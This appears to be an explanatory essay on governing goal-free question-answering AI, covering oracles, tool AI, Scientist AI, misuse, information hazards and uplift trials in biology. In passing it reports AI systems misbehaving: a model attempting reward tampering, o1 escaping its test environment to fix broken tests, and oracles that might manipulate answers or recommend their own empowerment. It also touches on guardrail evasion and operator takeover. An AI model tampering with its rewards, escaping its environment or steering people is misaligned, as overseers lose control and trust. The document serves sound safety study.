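# Governing question-answering AI without goals of its own, where the main risk is the help it gives its users

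## What question-answering AI and uplift are

A question-answering AI, or oracle, answers questions and takes no other action in the world. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined oracles as a way to limit the danger from a machine more intelligent than any human. Such a machine would have great power to steer the future toward its goals, which might be flawed, but an oracle could do so only through its answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes a system with no goals at all, called Scientist AI.

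A system without goals would still help anyone who asks it a question, and some of those people may want to do harm. Researchers call the difference this help makes "uplift". If the design works, governing the system would largely mean finding out how much uplift it gives, and deciding who may have its help and on what terms.

### One request put to an oracle, a tool and an agent

Suppose a farmer's maize is dying and an agronomist wants to know why. The agronomist gives an oracle a description of the leaves, the soil test results and the month's rainfall. The oracle answers that a root fungus is the most likely cause, that a zinc deficiency is the next most likely, and that a laboratory test of the roots would settle the question. It does nothing beyond answering, so the test happens only if the agronomist orders it.

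A tool AI is an AI that a person uses for a task and that takes no steps of its own towards an aim. Holden Karnofsky, then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained the idea with Google Maps in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). The program scores many possible routes on distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The user can then change a setting, look again or ignore the result. A crop-diagnosis tool would similarly score each possible disease against data from the field and show the ranking. An agronomist could then rule out frost damage and run it again.

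An agent chooses and carries out a series of actions to reach a goal. Told to save the crop, an agent might search the farm's records, order the root test, read the result, buy a fungicide and reset the irrigation, choosing each step based on the one before. The agronomist might learn about the fungicide only after the agent had bought it. Developers build agents by connecting a model to software such as a web browser, a memory and a computer interface, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science of general-purpose AI. Mistakes by agents can do more damage, according to the same survey, because people have fewer chances to step in.

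Karnofsky reduced the difference between a tool and an agent to a single line of a program. Both begin by working out which action $A$ would give the highest value of some quantity $P$, such as the expected harvest, on the available data $D$:

$$A^* = \arg\max_{A} \; P(A; D)$$

A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the other actions that scored well and the likely consequences of $A^*$, whereas an agent executes $A^*$. Karnofsky expected that programmers could keep calculation and execution separate in very capable systems, since they could do so in nearly all the software of the time. People had written most of that software by hand, but today's general-purpose models learn from data, which makes it harder to look inside one and confirm that the two steps are separate.

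A question-answering AI without goals of its own is both an "oracle" and a "tool", two terms that are easy to confuse. It is an oracle because it only outputs answers, and a tool because it has no aim. Karnofsky complained that discussions of oracles assumed the AI had an aim. They described an AI with a utility function (a formal score that it acts to raise), whose makers had either locked it in a box or carefully designed it to have the aim of answering helpfully.

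From the outside, an oracle can also be hard to tell from an agent. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) describes systems that return a response to the caller, as any oracle does, but that have goal-directed control, access to an environment such as files and databases, or both. Such a system might split the agronomist's question into smaller ones, check partial results, revise its plan and decide when to stop, but the agronomist would still see one paragraph. Its goal comes with the question rather than carrying over from one user to the next, but the system does plan and may act. Product labels are little help because people use the word "agent" so loosely. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) found it applied to everything from a single prompt and response to customer-support systems that work through many steps.

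### Four sources of harm

Even a question about dying maize can end badly, and it can do so in four separate ways.

The system may have aims of its own. Misalignment means that a system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. For example, an oracle that aims to answer as many questions correctly as possible might nudge the agronomist towards easier questions.

A person may also deliberately use the system to cause harm, which is called misuse. A saboteur could ask the same oracle which disease a region's maize resists least, and the oracle, working as designed, could answer as carefully as it did for the agronomist.

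A true answer can lead to accidental harm even when the user means well. For example, the agronomist might grow the fungus in a greenhouse to confirm the diagnosis, and spores might escape into the next field. Biologists distinguish this problem from deliberate misuse. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) defines biosecurity as dealing with the deliberate or unauthorised making, acquiring or releasing of harmful organisms, and biosafety as dealing with accidental exposure, release or harm in the course of legitimate research.

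The last source is the plain wrong answer, as when the oracle blames drought and the farmer waters the field, which helps the fungus thrive. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a false statement that a model presents as fact. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of earlier models in which 19% of the answers to medical questions were potentially harmful. Such errors don't require a hidden aim. Karnofsky accepted that a tool could misread a question and rank the wrong option first without any trickery.

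It matters which of the four problems we face, because a remedy for one can leave another untouched or make it worse. Checking who is asking might stop the saboteur, but it would do nothing about the spores. Making the oracle more accurate would spare farmers some bad advice but also help the saboteur.

### Uplift

Uplift is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a task, compared with relying on the other resources available to them. A question-answering AI that correctly identifies a root fungus gives hardly any uplift to an agronomist who would have found the same diagnosis in a handbook, but it may give a great deal to a farmer who has neither a handbook nor an agronomist to consult.

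Measuring uplift requires choosing a baseline. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a trial of large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots, on biology tasks that people do at a computer. One group of novices could use several models as they liked, while the other had only the internet. The researchers looked for a "meaningful additive advantage" in the first group.

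The baseline for measuring uplift changes over time. Once anyone can download a model that recognises the fungus, a new model with the same skill adds little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a related term, marginal risk, for the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

"Uplift" is a common term without a settled definition, so two developers could both report low uplift and mean quite different things. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compared how four organisations use the word and found that their definitions contradict one another. RAND, an American policy research institute, counts any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, means the help that bad actors might get with harmful tasks in the real world.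 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also concentrates on harm, specifically chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, but its definition doesn't tell researchers how to measure uplift. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, seldom uses the word, and has used it for the difference between one version of a model and the next, which doesn't involve human performance.

"Uplift" also implies improvement, as the same paper points out, but giving someone a model can have no effect or a negative one. A farmer who trusts a model's confident but wrong diagnosis may do worse than one who searched the web.

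How much a person gains from a model depends heavily on what they already know, and the gain does not necessarily shrink steadily as knowledge grows. According to Chan and colleagues, novices get easier access to information but still lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill learned at the laboratory bench. People with a basic university training in biology may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Experts from a neighbouring field can use a model to work on unfamiliar topics. Specialists in the field itself mostly gain speed, breadth and help when an experiment goes wrong.

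How much AI help matters also depends on the user's resources. Someone working alone still has to carry out the physical work, while an organised group can pool skills and equipment to act on the same information. States are already so capable that their relative gain may be small, but a modest improvement may still matter more for a state with specialist staff, private data and automated laboratories than a large one does for a lone amateur. Chan and colleagues therefore want evaluators to report uplift separately for different groups of users. A single figure for a model would hide most of what a regulator needs to know. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges continuing disagreement over whether AI mainly makes capable people more efficient or mainly lets beginners attempt what they could not attempt before.

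### Dual use and information hazards

Much of what would help a saboteur would also help an agronomist. Dual-use science is research and technology that people can use for good, such as in medicine or energy, but could also misuse to cause harm. In biology, the materials and equipment overlap too, so an observer may find it hard to tell weapons work from useful research.

Chan and colleagues give an example from drug discovery. A team had a model that proposed new molecules while avoiding toxic ones. When researchers reversed the objective to favour toxicity, the model listed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules within hours, including both known agents and new ones. Much work would remain to make any of them. But the researchers produced the list by reversing the objective of a useful model, without a separate research programme.

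Dual use is a property of research or technology, whereas an information hazard is a risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term, and his *Information Hazards* (2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition is deliberately restricted to true information, so it covers an oracle's correct answers to a saboteur but not its mistakes.

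A few of the hazards in Bostrom's catalogue bear directly on question-answering AI. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, while an idea hazard can come from a general idea without any details. The idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and sometimes just showing that something is possible is enough to get others working on it.

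An attention hazard arises when someone points to ideas or data that are already public. An adversary has to search through countless ways of doing harm for one that is likely to succeed, so anything that picks out the most potent ones shortens the search. A system that scores and ranks options does this, even if every item on its list is already public. Bostrom therefore thinks it is a mistake to assume that discussing an idea can do no further harm once the idea is public.

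Bostrom also warns that clumsy attempts to suppress a subject often backfire, because an adversary who notices the attempt may conclude that the secret is worth having. He provides terms for discussing these hazards but makes no claim about how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of open knowledge.

### Why the life sciences are the usual comparison

Biologists, and the people who fund and regulate them, have had decades to write rules for knowledge that can both heal and harm, and few other fields have as much practice at this. Bengio and colleagues name two precedents for caution towards a risk that is severe but of unknown likelihood. One is biology's handling of dual-use research and of gain-of-function research, which gives a biological agent new or stronger properties, such as easier spread. Biology and AI governance also overlap in subject matter. The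 *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 several major AI developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons.

Rules in the life sciences govern named projects, papers and materials, whereas a model answers millions of questions that nobody planned. This large difference affects every idea borrowed from biology. A review committee can read a proposal before the work starts and see which organism the researchers will use and what they plan to do with it. An editor has a finished manuscript to assess, and a vial of a dangerous pathogen is kept in a specific freezer. A model's answer does not exist until someone asks for it, and the developer may know almost nothing about that person.

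Engineers call a setting like this an open-ended domain, meaning it has so many possible situations that developers typically cannot foresee and test every use. The same model may receive nearly identical questions from the agronomist with the dying maize and from the saboteur. A committee approves a specific research project, but whoever writes a rule for a model has to write it for kinds of questions and users before any particular case comes up.

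## Working out whether removing goals moves the risk to the users

Whoever writes rules for a question-answering system has to decide whose aims the rules should guard against. If the system has no aims, attention naturally turns to the people who use it. The argument runs as follows:

1. Doing harm takes an aim and the ability to carry it out.
2. A question-answering system without goals supplies only ability.
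3. Therefore the aims behind any harm done with its help come from its users.

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness, which means preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. In their view, an AI needs all three to escape human control, so removing one should prevent most such cases. Deliberate harm by a person also requires all three, but the person and an AI can supply them jointly. A saboteur who asks an oracle about maize diseases already has a goal and the ability to act on it, and lacks only the knowledge.

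Harm requires an aim only when it is deliberate. A greenhouse fungus can escape, or a wrong diagnosis can ruin a crop, without anyone intending it. Harm can also come from many people acting on reasonable answers at once. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen gives the example of navigation apps, which can worsen traffic in an area by sending each driver along the route that looks best for that driver. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) gives larger examples of such structural risks, including militaries that move towards autonomous weapons because each fears that its opponents will.

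The argument therefore supports only the claim that the aims behind deliberate harm come from people. Even this holds only if developers can build a system without goals and people leave it that way.

### Tool AI and oracles

Karnofsky proposed tool AI as an alternative to the approach of the Singularity Institute, a research charity, which was to give a very powerful AI a carefully chosen goal. He put the chance of disaster from that approach above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument that the goal was safe. A small error in the goal, or in the AI's model of the world, could be ruinous, and nobody would have tested the theory first. With tool AI, a person reads the options before anything happens.

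One objection was that a tool would have to act to gather data. Karnofsky replied that a tool takes its data as fixed and can report which further data would help, and why. Other critics expected programmers to build agents anyway, to gain power before rival teams did. Karnofsky thought such people would also ignore any theory of safe goals, and that the right response was security measures to stop them from launching unsafe agents. So the case for tool AI already relied partly on controls on people in 2012.

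In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute classed tool AI as a planning oracle that does not modify itself. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* summarizes him as also arguing that building one would be far from trivial, and that general AI would not obviously develop that way.

Karnofsky classed the oracle that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom described in 2012 as a boxed system, one that keeps a goal but loses most of its ways of acting on it. Isolation guarantees little if the goal is wrong, a point that *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) credits to the 2012 paper. For example, an oracle that aims at accurate predictions over the long term could do better by using its answers to make the world more predictable.

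Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke tried to correct this incentive in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017). Their counterfactual oracle still seeks a reward, but it can earn one only when its answer goes unread. Before anyone sees the answer, a chance event decides whether to hide it from everyone. If the answer stays hidden, an automatic process later compares it with what happened and awards a score $S$. The reward $R$ is therefore:

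$$R = \begin{cases} S(\text{answer}, \text{outcome}) & \text{if nobody reads the answer} \\ 0 & \text{if somebody reads it} \end{cases}$$

An oracle that is rewarded for accuracy only when nobody sees its answer has no reason to manipulate people with that answer. If it is asked for next month's maize price, it does best by forecasting what the price would be if nobody saw the forecast. It gains nothing by frightening traders into selling, because it gets no reward when traders see the answer. The method suits only questions whose answers somebody can check later. The oracle also still has a goal, so its safety depends on it pursuing nothing except this reward.

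### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues want to do without a reward for acting on the world altogether. Their Scientist AI would have two parts. The first, a world model, takes a body of observations and generates theories of cause and effect that might explain them. It keeps many theories at once and weighs them by Bayes' rule. A theory $T$ gains weight if it makes the data $D$ likely, and loses weight if it is long:

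$$P(T \mid D) \propto P(D \mid T)\, 2^{-\ell(T)}$$

Here $\ell(T)$ is the length of the theory in bits, so each extra bit halves its starting weight. The second part, an inference machine, takes a question $X$ and a possible answer $Y$, and estimates the probability of $Y$ by averaging over the theories:

$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T P(Y \mid X, T)\, P(T \mid D)$$

Suppose the world model gives a weight of 0.7 to a root fungus and 0.3 to a zinc deficiency, and the agronomist asks whether a dose of zinc will save the maize. If the chance of recovery is 0.1 under the fungus theory and 0.8 under the zinc theory, the answer is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31. A system that used only the more likely theory would answer 0.1, and the agronomist might give up on a cheap remedy. Real questions involve far too many theories to calculate this sum directly, so a neural network would learn to approximate it,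 partly from examples that the world model generates.

Bengio and colleagues give several reasons for expecting no agent to emerge. Training fits the network to a fixed set of data, so it can't improve its training score by changing the world. Each properly posed question has a single correct probability, which leaves no room to choose an answer for its effects. The system starts afresh with every question, so it can't carry a plan from one to the next. A hidden goal would make a theory longer and so lower its starting weight, by a factor of 1,024 for ten extra bits. Working out a secret plan would use computing power that the network needs for accurate answers.

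These reasons are strongest for an ideal version of the system. A real network only approximates the correct probability, so something else could shape the answer within the remaining error. A question also has no single correct answer if it assumes something the system considers impossible, because calculating the probability then means dividing zero by zero. Bengio and colleagues would have the system reject such questions. They expect more computing power to bring answers closer to the correct ones, but when they wrote, researchers had tried the methods only on short theories in particular fields, with networks much smaller than those of leading models.

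Today's leading models are very different from this design. Bengio and colleagues say that a language model trained only to predict human text has no goals in their sense, but that developers usually give it some when they train it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. The leading models also do more than answer questions in chat, since they carry out long tasks as agents.

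Removing agency would address one kind of harm, reward tampering, in which an agent takes control of the mechanism that scores its work and gives itself high marks. The agent would then have a reason to seek power and resources, so that nobody could stop the rewards. Bengio and colleagues report that a leading AI developer had already seen one model attempt reward tampering and fail. A system that could only return probabilities, and had no stake in its score, would be unable to tamper with it and would have no reason to try.

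### Answers that change what they predict

Even an oracle with no goals affects the world, because people act on what it tells them. A forecast that changes the outcome it describes is called a performative prediction. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an election forecast that influences the vote.

Suppose someone asks whether a bank will fail this month. If the oracle answers 5%, depositors leave their money where it is, and the chance of failure is indeed 5%. If it answers 90%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 90%. Write $f(p)$ for the chance of failure once the oracle has announced $p$. A forecast is accurate whenever

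$$f(p) = p$$

and here two forecasts are. Accuracy can't decide between them, so some accident of the system's design or training will, and the result could be a ruined bank. The person who asked may have wanted nothing of the kind.

Bengio and colleagues reply that users can ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer. The system can answer without treating that premise as true, as long as the question is consistent. A second copy of Scientist AI could then estimate whether revealing the first copy's answer would cause harm.

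This stops the system from picking an outcome, but people still react to what they read. If the bank's chance of failing is 30% with no announcement, publishing that figure may be enough to start a run. The second copy would have to predict the reaction, and somebody would have to decide how much harm justifies withholding a true answer. The remedy also fails if the system's data rule out a world in which nobody reads its answers, because the question then assumes something impossible and has no single correct answer.

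### Goals that arise in training

Developers don't write a model's goals into its code, so they can't simply delete them. They train a network until it performs well, and the training may produce goals that nobody chose. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, an online companion to a book on AI risk, argues that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, whether or not the engineers want this. One example it gives is OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests.

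A powerful search for answers might have a similar effect. In a passage of *Superintelligence* (2014) that Branwen quotes, Bostrom imagines a programmer who tells the software only what counts as a solution. The software first plans how to search, and a good plan for a hard search might begin with acquiring more computers and getting rid of people who could interrupt it. *Tools want to become agents* finds a problem in the answers themselves. The best plan for reaching a goal makes good use of every available resource, and the AI itself is one of the most useful. A tool that only recommends the best plan may therefore recommend that its owner let it act.

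Branwen thought this sort of danger was mostly theoretical until GPT-3, an OpenAI model that had learned only to predict text, proved good at imitating agents. Writers have goals, and a model that continues their writing may reproduce those goals. Bengio and colleagues share the concern and would train Scientist AI to explain what people write instead of imitating it. The system would treat "someone wrote X" as an event with causes, such as the writer's intentions, and separately estimate whether X is true.

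The researchers proposing Scientist AI accept that some danger remains. If users ask for plans of action, choosing the plans most likely to succeed might resemble maximising a reward, and could bring back the pursuit of power and resources as a means to an end. They again propose asking the AI about an imagined world in which it has no influence, and having another copy check for harm. Scientist AI is a research plan, so the claim that it would stay free of goals is supported by argument but has not yet been tested on a full system.

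### Turning an oracle into an agent

Anyone who can question a goal-free system can build an agent around it. The user asks which action would best advance some goal, carries it out, and includes the result in the next question. A short program can run this loop without the user. The system still starts afresh with each question, but the program stores the goal and a record of events, providing the memory that Scientist AI lacks by design.

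The argument holds in one sense, because the goal came from the user. But even when the user means well, the loop may take steps that nobody wanted. If a user told it to produce the largest possible harvest, it might buy up the whole district's water. That would be misalignment, even though the system's central part has no goals. Bengio and colleagues accept that users could build such an agent on purpose or by accident.

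Branwen gives two reasons to expect people to do so. The first is speed. If a human overseer takes up half the time needed for each financial trade, even infinitely fast software can only double the pace. More generally, if people account for a share $h$ of the total time, faster software can speed up the process by at most a factor of $1/h$. A firm that removes the person escapes this limit. The person may not be adding much safety anyway, because people who mostly approve a machine's choices lose the skill to correct them. In chess matches between teams that each paired humans with computers, wins increasingly came from mistakes by the opposing human from around 2007.

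Branwen also expects agents to become more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to run next. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict moves in human games, then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. When action wouldn't help, an agent can also just answer questions, so in principle, with enough data, the best agent should never do worse than the best tool.

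Leading developers now offer their models as agents, which supports Branwen's view of what people would choose. This doesn't show that every valuable use needs an agent, and Bengio and colleagues argue that scientific research does not. Their system would propose experiments based on how much each would reduce uncertainty about which theory is correct, and people would carry them out. The limit on speed also matters less in research. If an experiment on maize takes a growing season, an hour of human review adds almost no delay.

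Bengio and colleagues would put a guardrail around the system to stop users from building agents. Another copy of the system would estimate the chance that a question or an answer leads to harm, and block the question or answer if that chance is above a set threshold. The guardrail would have to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, or that AI might find a way around it. They add that technical measures won't be enough without laws and international treaties.

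### Operators with sole access

The users include the company or government that runs an oracle, as well as members of the public. The operator can use the oracle without the limits it sets for everyone else, and can switch off the guardrail. In another passage that Branwen quotes, Bostrom warned that even an oracle working exactly as intended could give its operator "a decisive strategic advantage", which the operator might not use for the common good.

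Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe how this might happen with an AI far more capable than people. A small group with a near-monopoly on the AI could take control covertly, or use it to persuade a population to accept them as leaders. The group need not include the AI's designers, because a dictator could coerce the designers. Anyone who stole the AI's parameters would be in much the same position as its designers.

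Vetting users doesn't reduce the operator's advantage, since the operator does the vetting. Wider access would reduce it but give more people a chance to misuse the system. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find that releasing a powerful model's parameters to everyone has both effects, and they don't reach a general conclusion about which is larger.

### The trade-off between misalignment and misuse

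Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also ask whether work that reduces misalignment makes misuse worse. They focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that surpasses people in virtually every kind of intellectual work, and they assume it pursues goals. People can't rely on a badly misaligned system to carry out a long plan, good or bad, but an aligned one tries to do what some group wants, and that group may want to dominate everyone else.

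They deny that this follows from the meaning of alignment alone. If developers aligned a system with everyone whose interests count morally, there would be no outsiders for it to disregard. Alignment also comes in degrees, so a system might be aligned enough to prevent an AI takeover but not enough to make catastrophic misuse likely. Whether reducing one risk increases the other therefore depends on the techniques developers actually use.

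One such technique is training on human ratings, which makes a model more helpful and honest, and so more likely to give a saboteur useful facts. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users regularly get round the refusals, and a little further training can remove them. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity to make it more honest, for example, but people with enough access could also use it to make the model less honest. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that some influential techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they call the matter necessarily speculative.

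They suggest that lowering a system's agency reduces the risk of misalignment but raises the risk of misuse. A superhuman agent with a firm goal of resisting misuse would probably succeed, but a system without agency can't resist on purpose. If they are right, removing goals would leave malicious users as the main danger and also remove something that might have stopped those users.

This argument holds only if the agent is far more capable than people and has the right goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung judge present-day agents differently, because these agents give attackers more openings than plain language models do and can cause worse damage once misdirected. Developers can also add refusals to a goal-free system from outside, as with the guardrail Bengio and colleagues propose. For the systems that regulators face now, removing agency probably reduces both risks.

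### What the impossibility results prove

Mattsson and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, if an oracle can't tell an agronomist from a saboteur, no answer it gives can reliably help only the agronomist.

They model a defender and an attacker in a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. An AI with unlimited computing power gives advice that both can read. Each side's best strategy is the one that guarantees it the best result against anything the other side does.

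Take a farmer with one guard and two grain stores, which hold 2 tonnes in the north and 4 tonnes in the south. Each night a saboteur can destroy whichever store has no guard. The AI advises the farmer to guard the north store on a random third of nights and the south store on the rest. The expected loss is then 4/3 tonnes wherever the saboteur strikes, because 2/3 × 2 and 1/3 × 4 are equal. The advice also tells the saboteur that both stores are worth attacking. What remains is to find the probability $q$ of attacking the north store at which the guard's position makes no difference:

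$$4(1-q) = 2q, \qquad q = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

The saboteur needs no help with a game this small. In a very large game, working out either side's strategy from scratch may be too hard. But once the attacker has the defender's strategy, they only have to solve a set of linear equations like this one.

The main theorem states that the following three properties cannot all hold:

- In every game, the AI tells the defender enough to work out the defender's best strategy.
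- In at least one game, the attacker does not learn enough to work out the attacker's best strategy.
- Both sides get the same advice, along with everything they need to interpret it.

The proof assumes that the attacker can solve the equations and can compute anything the defender can, which rules out a secret key that would let only the defender read the advice. It covers almost all games, excluding only those with certain ties between strategies. The theorem is interesting only if the attacker couldn't have found the strategy unaided, and that depends on an unproved conjecture that solving such equations is strictly easier than solving the games.

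"Harm" here means only that the attacker learns the best strategy, whether or not the advice leaves the defender worse off. A farmer who follows the advice loses at most 4/3 tonnes a night on average, however much the saboteur knows. The saboteur gains a guarantee of doing at least that much damage. The theorem covers only complete help in every game, so it does not rule out answers that help the defender a good deal and the attacker less.

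Other results in the paper depend on the situation. In one game, a defender and an opponent each choose one of two places to search for treasure, and they split it if they choose the same place, even the wrong one. Each can expect half of it. Telling only the defender where the treasure is raises the defender's expected share to three quarters, but telling both players leaves it at a half. In another game, publishing everything gains the defender nothing, but publishing only selected facts raises the defender's expected payoff from a half to three quarters. An oracle whose answers are public can therefore sometimes still favour defenders if it chooses carefully what to reveal.

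A helpful AI can also do damage merely by existing. Mattsson and colleagues describe a non-zero-sum game in which the AI can prove publicly that a defender is strong. Attackers then take a defender's silence as a sign of weakness and launch a major attack. The defender's expected payoff falls from 2 without the AI to −3.5 with it.

The main theorem depends on who receives what information, and its proof doesn't involve the AI's goals, so removing them cannot lift the limit. Developers can give less complete help or find out more about who is asking. Mattsson and colleagues mention vetting users in advance, as developers already do for some of their newest models. They also suggest asking follow-up questions that a real defender could answer more easily than an attacker, although an attacker with enough to gain could learn to imitate a defender.

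### When the claim holds

Removing an AI's goals moves the risk to its users only under several conditions. The harm has to be deliberate, since accidents and wrong answers can do harm without an ill-intentioned user. The system must lack goals, so its training must not reward it for effects on the world, and someone needs to test whether the training worked. Questions have to concern outcomes that the answer won't change, or someone has to consider what publishing the answer would do. A person must decide on each action, because a program that acts on every answer can take steps its owner never wanted. "Users" also has to include the operator and anyone who steals the system.

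Today's leading models don't meet the condition about goals, and they only sometimes meet the one about human decisions. When a person asks a model a question and then decides what to do, the argument is roughly right, and the person's intentions matter most. The argument fails when the same model works through a long task alone. A rule that relies on the argument should therefore apply to a particular way of using a model, and stop applying when someone connects that model to software that acts on its answers.

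## Measuring how much a model helps its users do harm

When a person asks a model a question and then decides what to do, the danger depends partly on how much the answer helps. Researchers measure this by giving one group of people a model and another group only the comparison resources, then counting how many in each group complete a task. Uplift is the difference between the two success rates:

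$$\text{uplift} = P(\text{success with the model}) - P(\text{success with the comparison resources})$$

Suppose 1% of people can complete a task with a search engine and 3% can complete it with a model. The absolute uplift is 2 percentage points, or two more people in every 100. The relative uplift is threefold. The same result can sound trivial or alarming depending on which figure a report uses.

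Anyone estimating harm needs the absolute increase in the success rate, because it can be multiplied by the number of attempts. If a model raised the rate from 1% to 3%, there would be about 20 more successes among 1,000 people who tried, but probably no more among five. The ratio alone is not enough, because a rise from 30% to 90% is also threefold but adds 60 successes per 100 attempts.

The ratio is useful when the task in a trial is easier than the real one. A researcher can estimate the success rate of real attempts separately and multiply it by the ratio from the trial. This works only if the ratio is the same for the real task, which the trial can't show.

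Some papers report an odds ratio instead, which compares the odds of success (successes divided by failures) in the two groups. The odds ratio is close to the ordinary ratio when success is rare, but can be far larger when success is common. A rise from 1% to 3% gives an odds ratio of 3.06, while a rise from 30% to 90% gives 21, although both triple the success rate.

### Choices in designing a trial

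Researchers first have to choose whose uplift to measure. Novices are more numerous and easier to recruit, but experts start much closer to being able to do serious harm.

The choice of baseline can matter as much as the choice of people. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), which describes the model and its tests, Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes significant uplift more narrowly, as capabilities that a malicious user could not find anywhere else. If a rival released an equally capable model, uplift in the narrower sense would disappear, but uplift over the tools of 2023 would stay the same.

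A developer can also compare each model with the one before it, but this doesn't show how much uplift has accumulated across releases. If each of five releases added 2 percentage points, the developer would report an uplift of 2 points five times, although users had gained 10 in total.

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot by METR, an independent evaluator, that compared Anthropic's Fable 5 with an older model, Opus 4.6, as the baseline. METR randomly assigned participants to one of the two models and gave them eight working hours to make a program run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast. The design suits studies of people who already work with AI, but it can't measure how much either model helps beyond an internet search.

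A comparison group with internet access but no AI is becoming harder to set up, because search engines now show AI answers. Researchers have to switch these answers off, which leaves the group with fewer tools than most people have at home.

Researchers next choose the task. They can't let volunteers make a weapon, so they use exam questions, written plans that experts grade, or hands-on work with harmless materials. They can also set a protective task that calls for similar skills, such as defending a crop against a new disease.

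Trials last from a few hours to about two months. A short trial gives participants little chance to learn from their mistakes, while a long one costs more and may finish after better models have come out.

Researchers must also decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on. A trial with safeguards on measures how much help an ordinary user could get from the model at the time of the trial, while a trial with them off measures how much help someone could get after stealing the model or finding a way past its refusals.

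### Trials on paper and on screen

The first large trials found little benefit from using a model. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), a RAND study, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had novices, students and experts write plans for attacks. Participants given one model scored slightly worse than those with only the internet, and participants given another scored slightly better. Neither difference was statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced it. The participants used public versions of the models, whose refusals hindered them.

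OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested how much GPT-4 helped 50 experts with doctorates and 50 students, using a research version with weaker safeguards. On a ten-point scale, the model raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. These gains were not statistically significant, but they suggest that experts might benefit more than beginners.

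Anthropic's 2025 trials found clearer gains. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with Claude 3.7 or Claude 4 did notably better at planning how to acquire a biological weapon, and this contributed to Anthropic's decision to give Claude Opus 4 stricter safeguards. The same paper criticizes earlier uplift studies for being very small, with as few as eight to ten people, and for usually testing one model at a time.

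Researchers from the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio recruited 57 novices for that paper. Ten people without a science background answered many questions, alternating between using several models and using only the internet. The other 47, who had a science background and some programming experience, mostly did one long task each under one of these two conditions. The longest tasks took up to 13 hours.

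Across eight sets of biology tasks, access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, an absolute uplift of about 12 percentage points and a relative uplift of about 3.4. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so chance is unlikely to explain the improvement. Safeguards were on, but 89.6% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past them.

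The models made no clear difference on one task, a virology design problem. People averaged 0.58 out of 1 without them and 0.53 with them. The researchers had given everyone the published paper that the task was based on, and they suspect that much of a model's usual help comes from finding such a paper. Some refusals and a missing part of the instructions also affected this task, so the explanation remains a guess.

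Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that experts had answered. The experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the result doesn't show that a novice with a model could replace an expert who had more time. The best model working alone did better than novices with models on most of the tasks where the researchers could compare them, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could provide.

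Anthropic's more recent trials mostly involve biologists with doctorates but no experience in weapons or biodefence. In one, participants had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for making a known virus. Six had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview with its safeguards removed. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

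Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those written with Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than the internet group, but nobody wrote a protocol that would have worked. In another five runs, Mythos Preview worked alone as an agent and averaged 4.0 critical failures, so the biologists using it seem to have added little.

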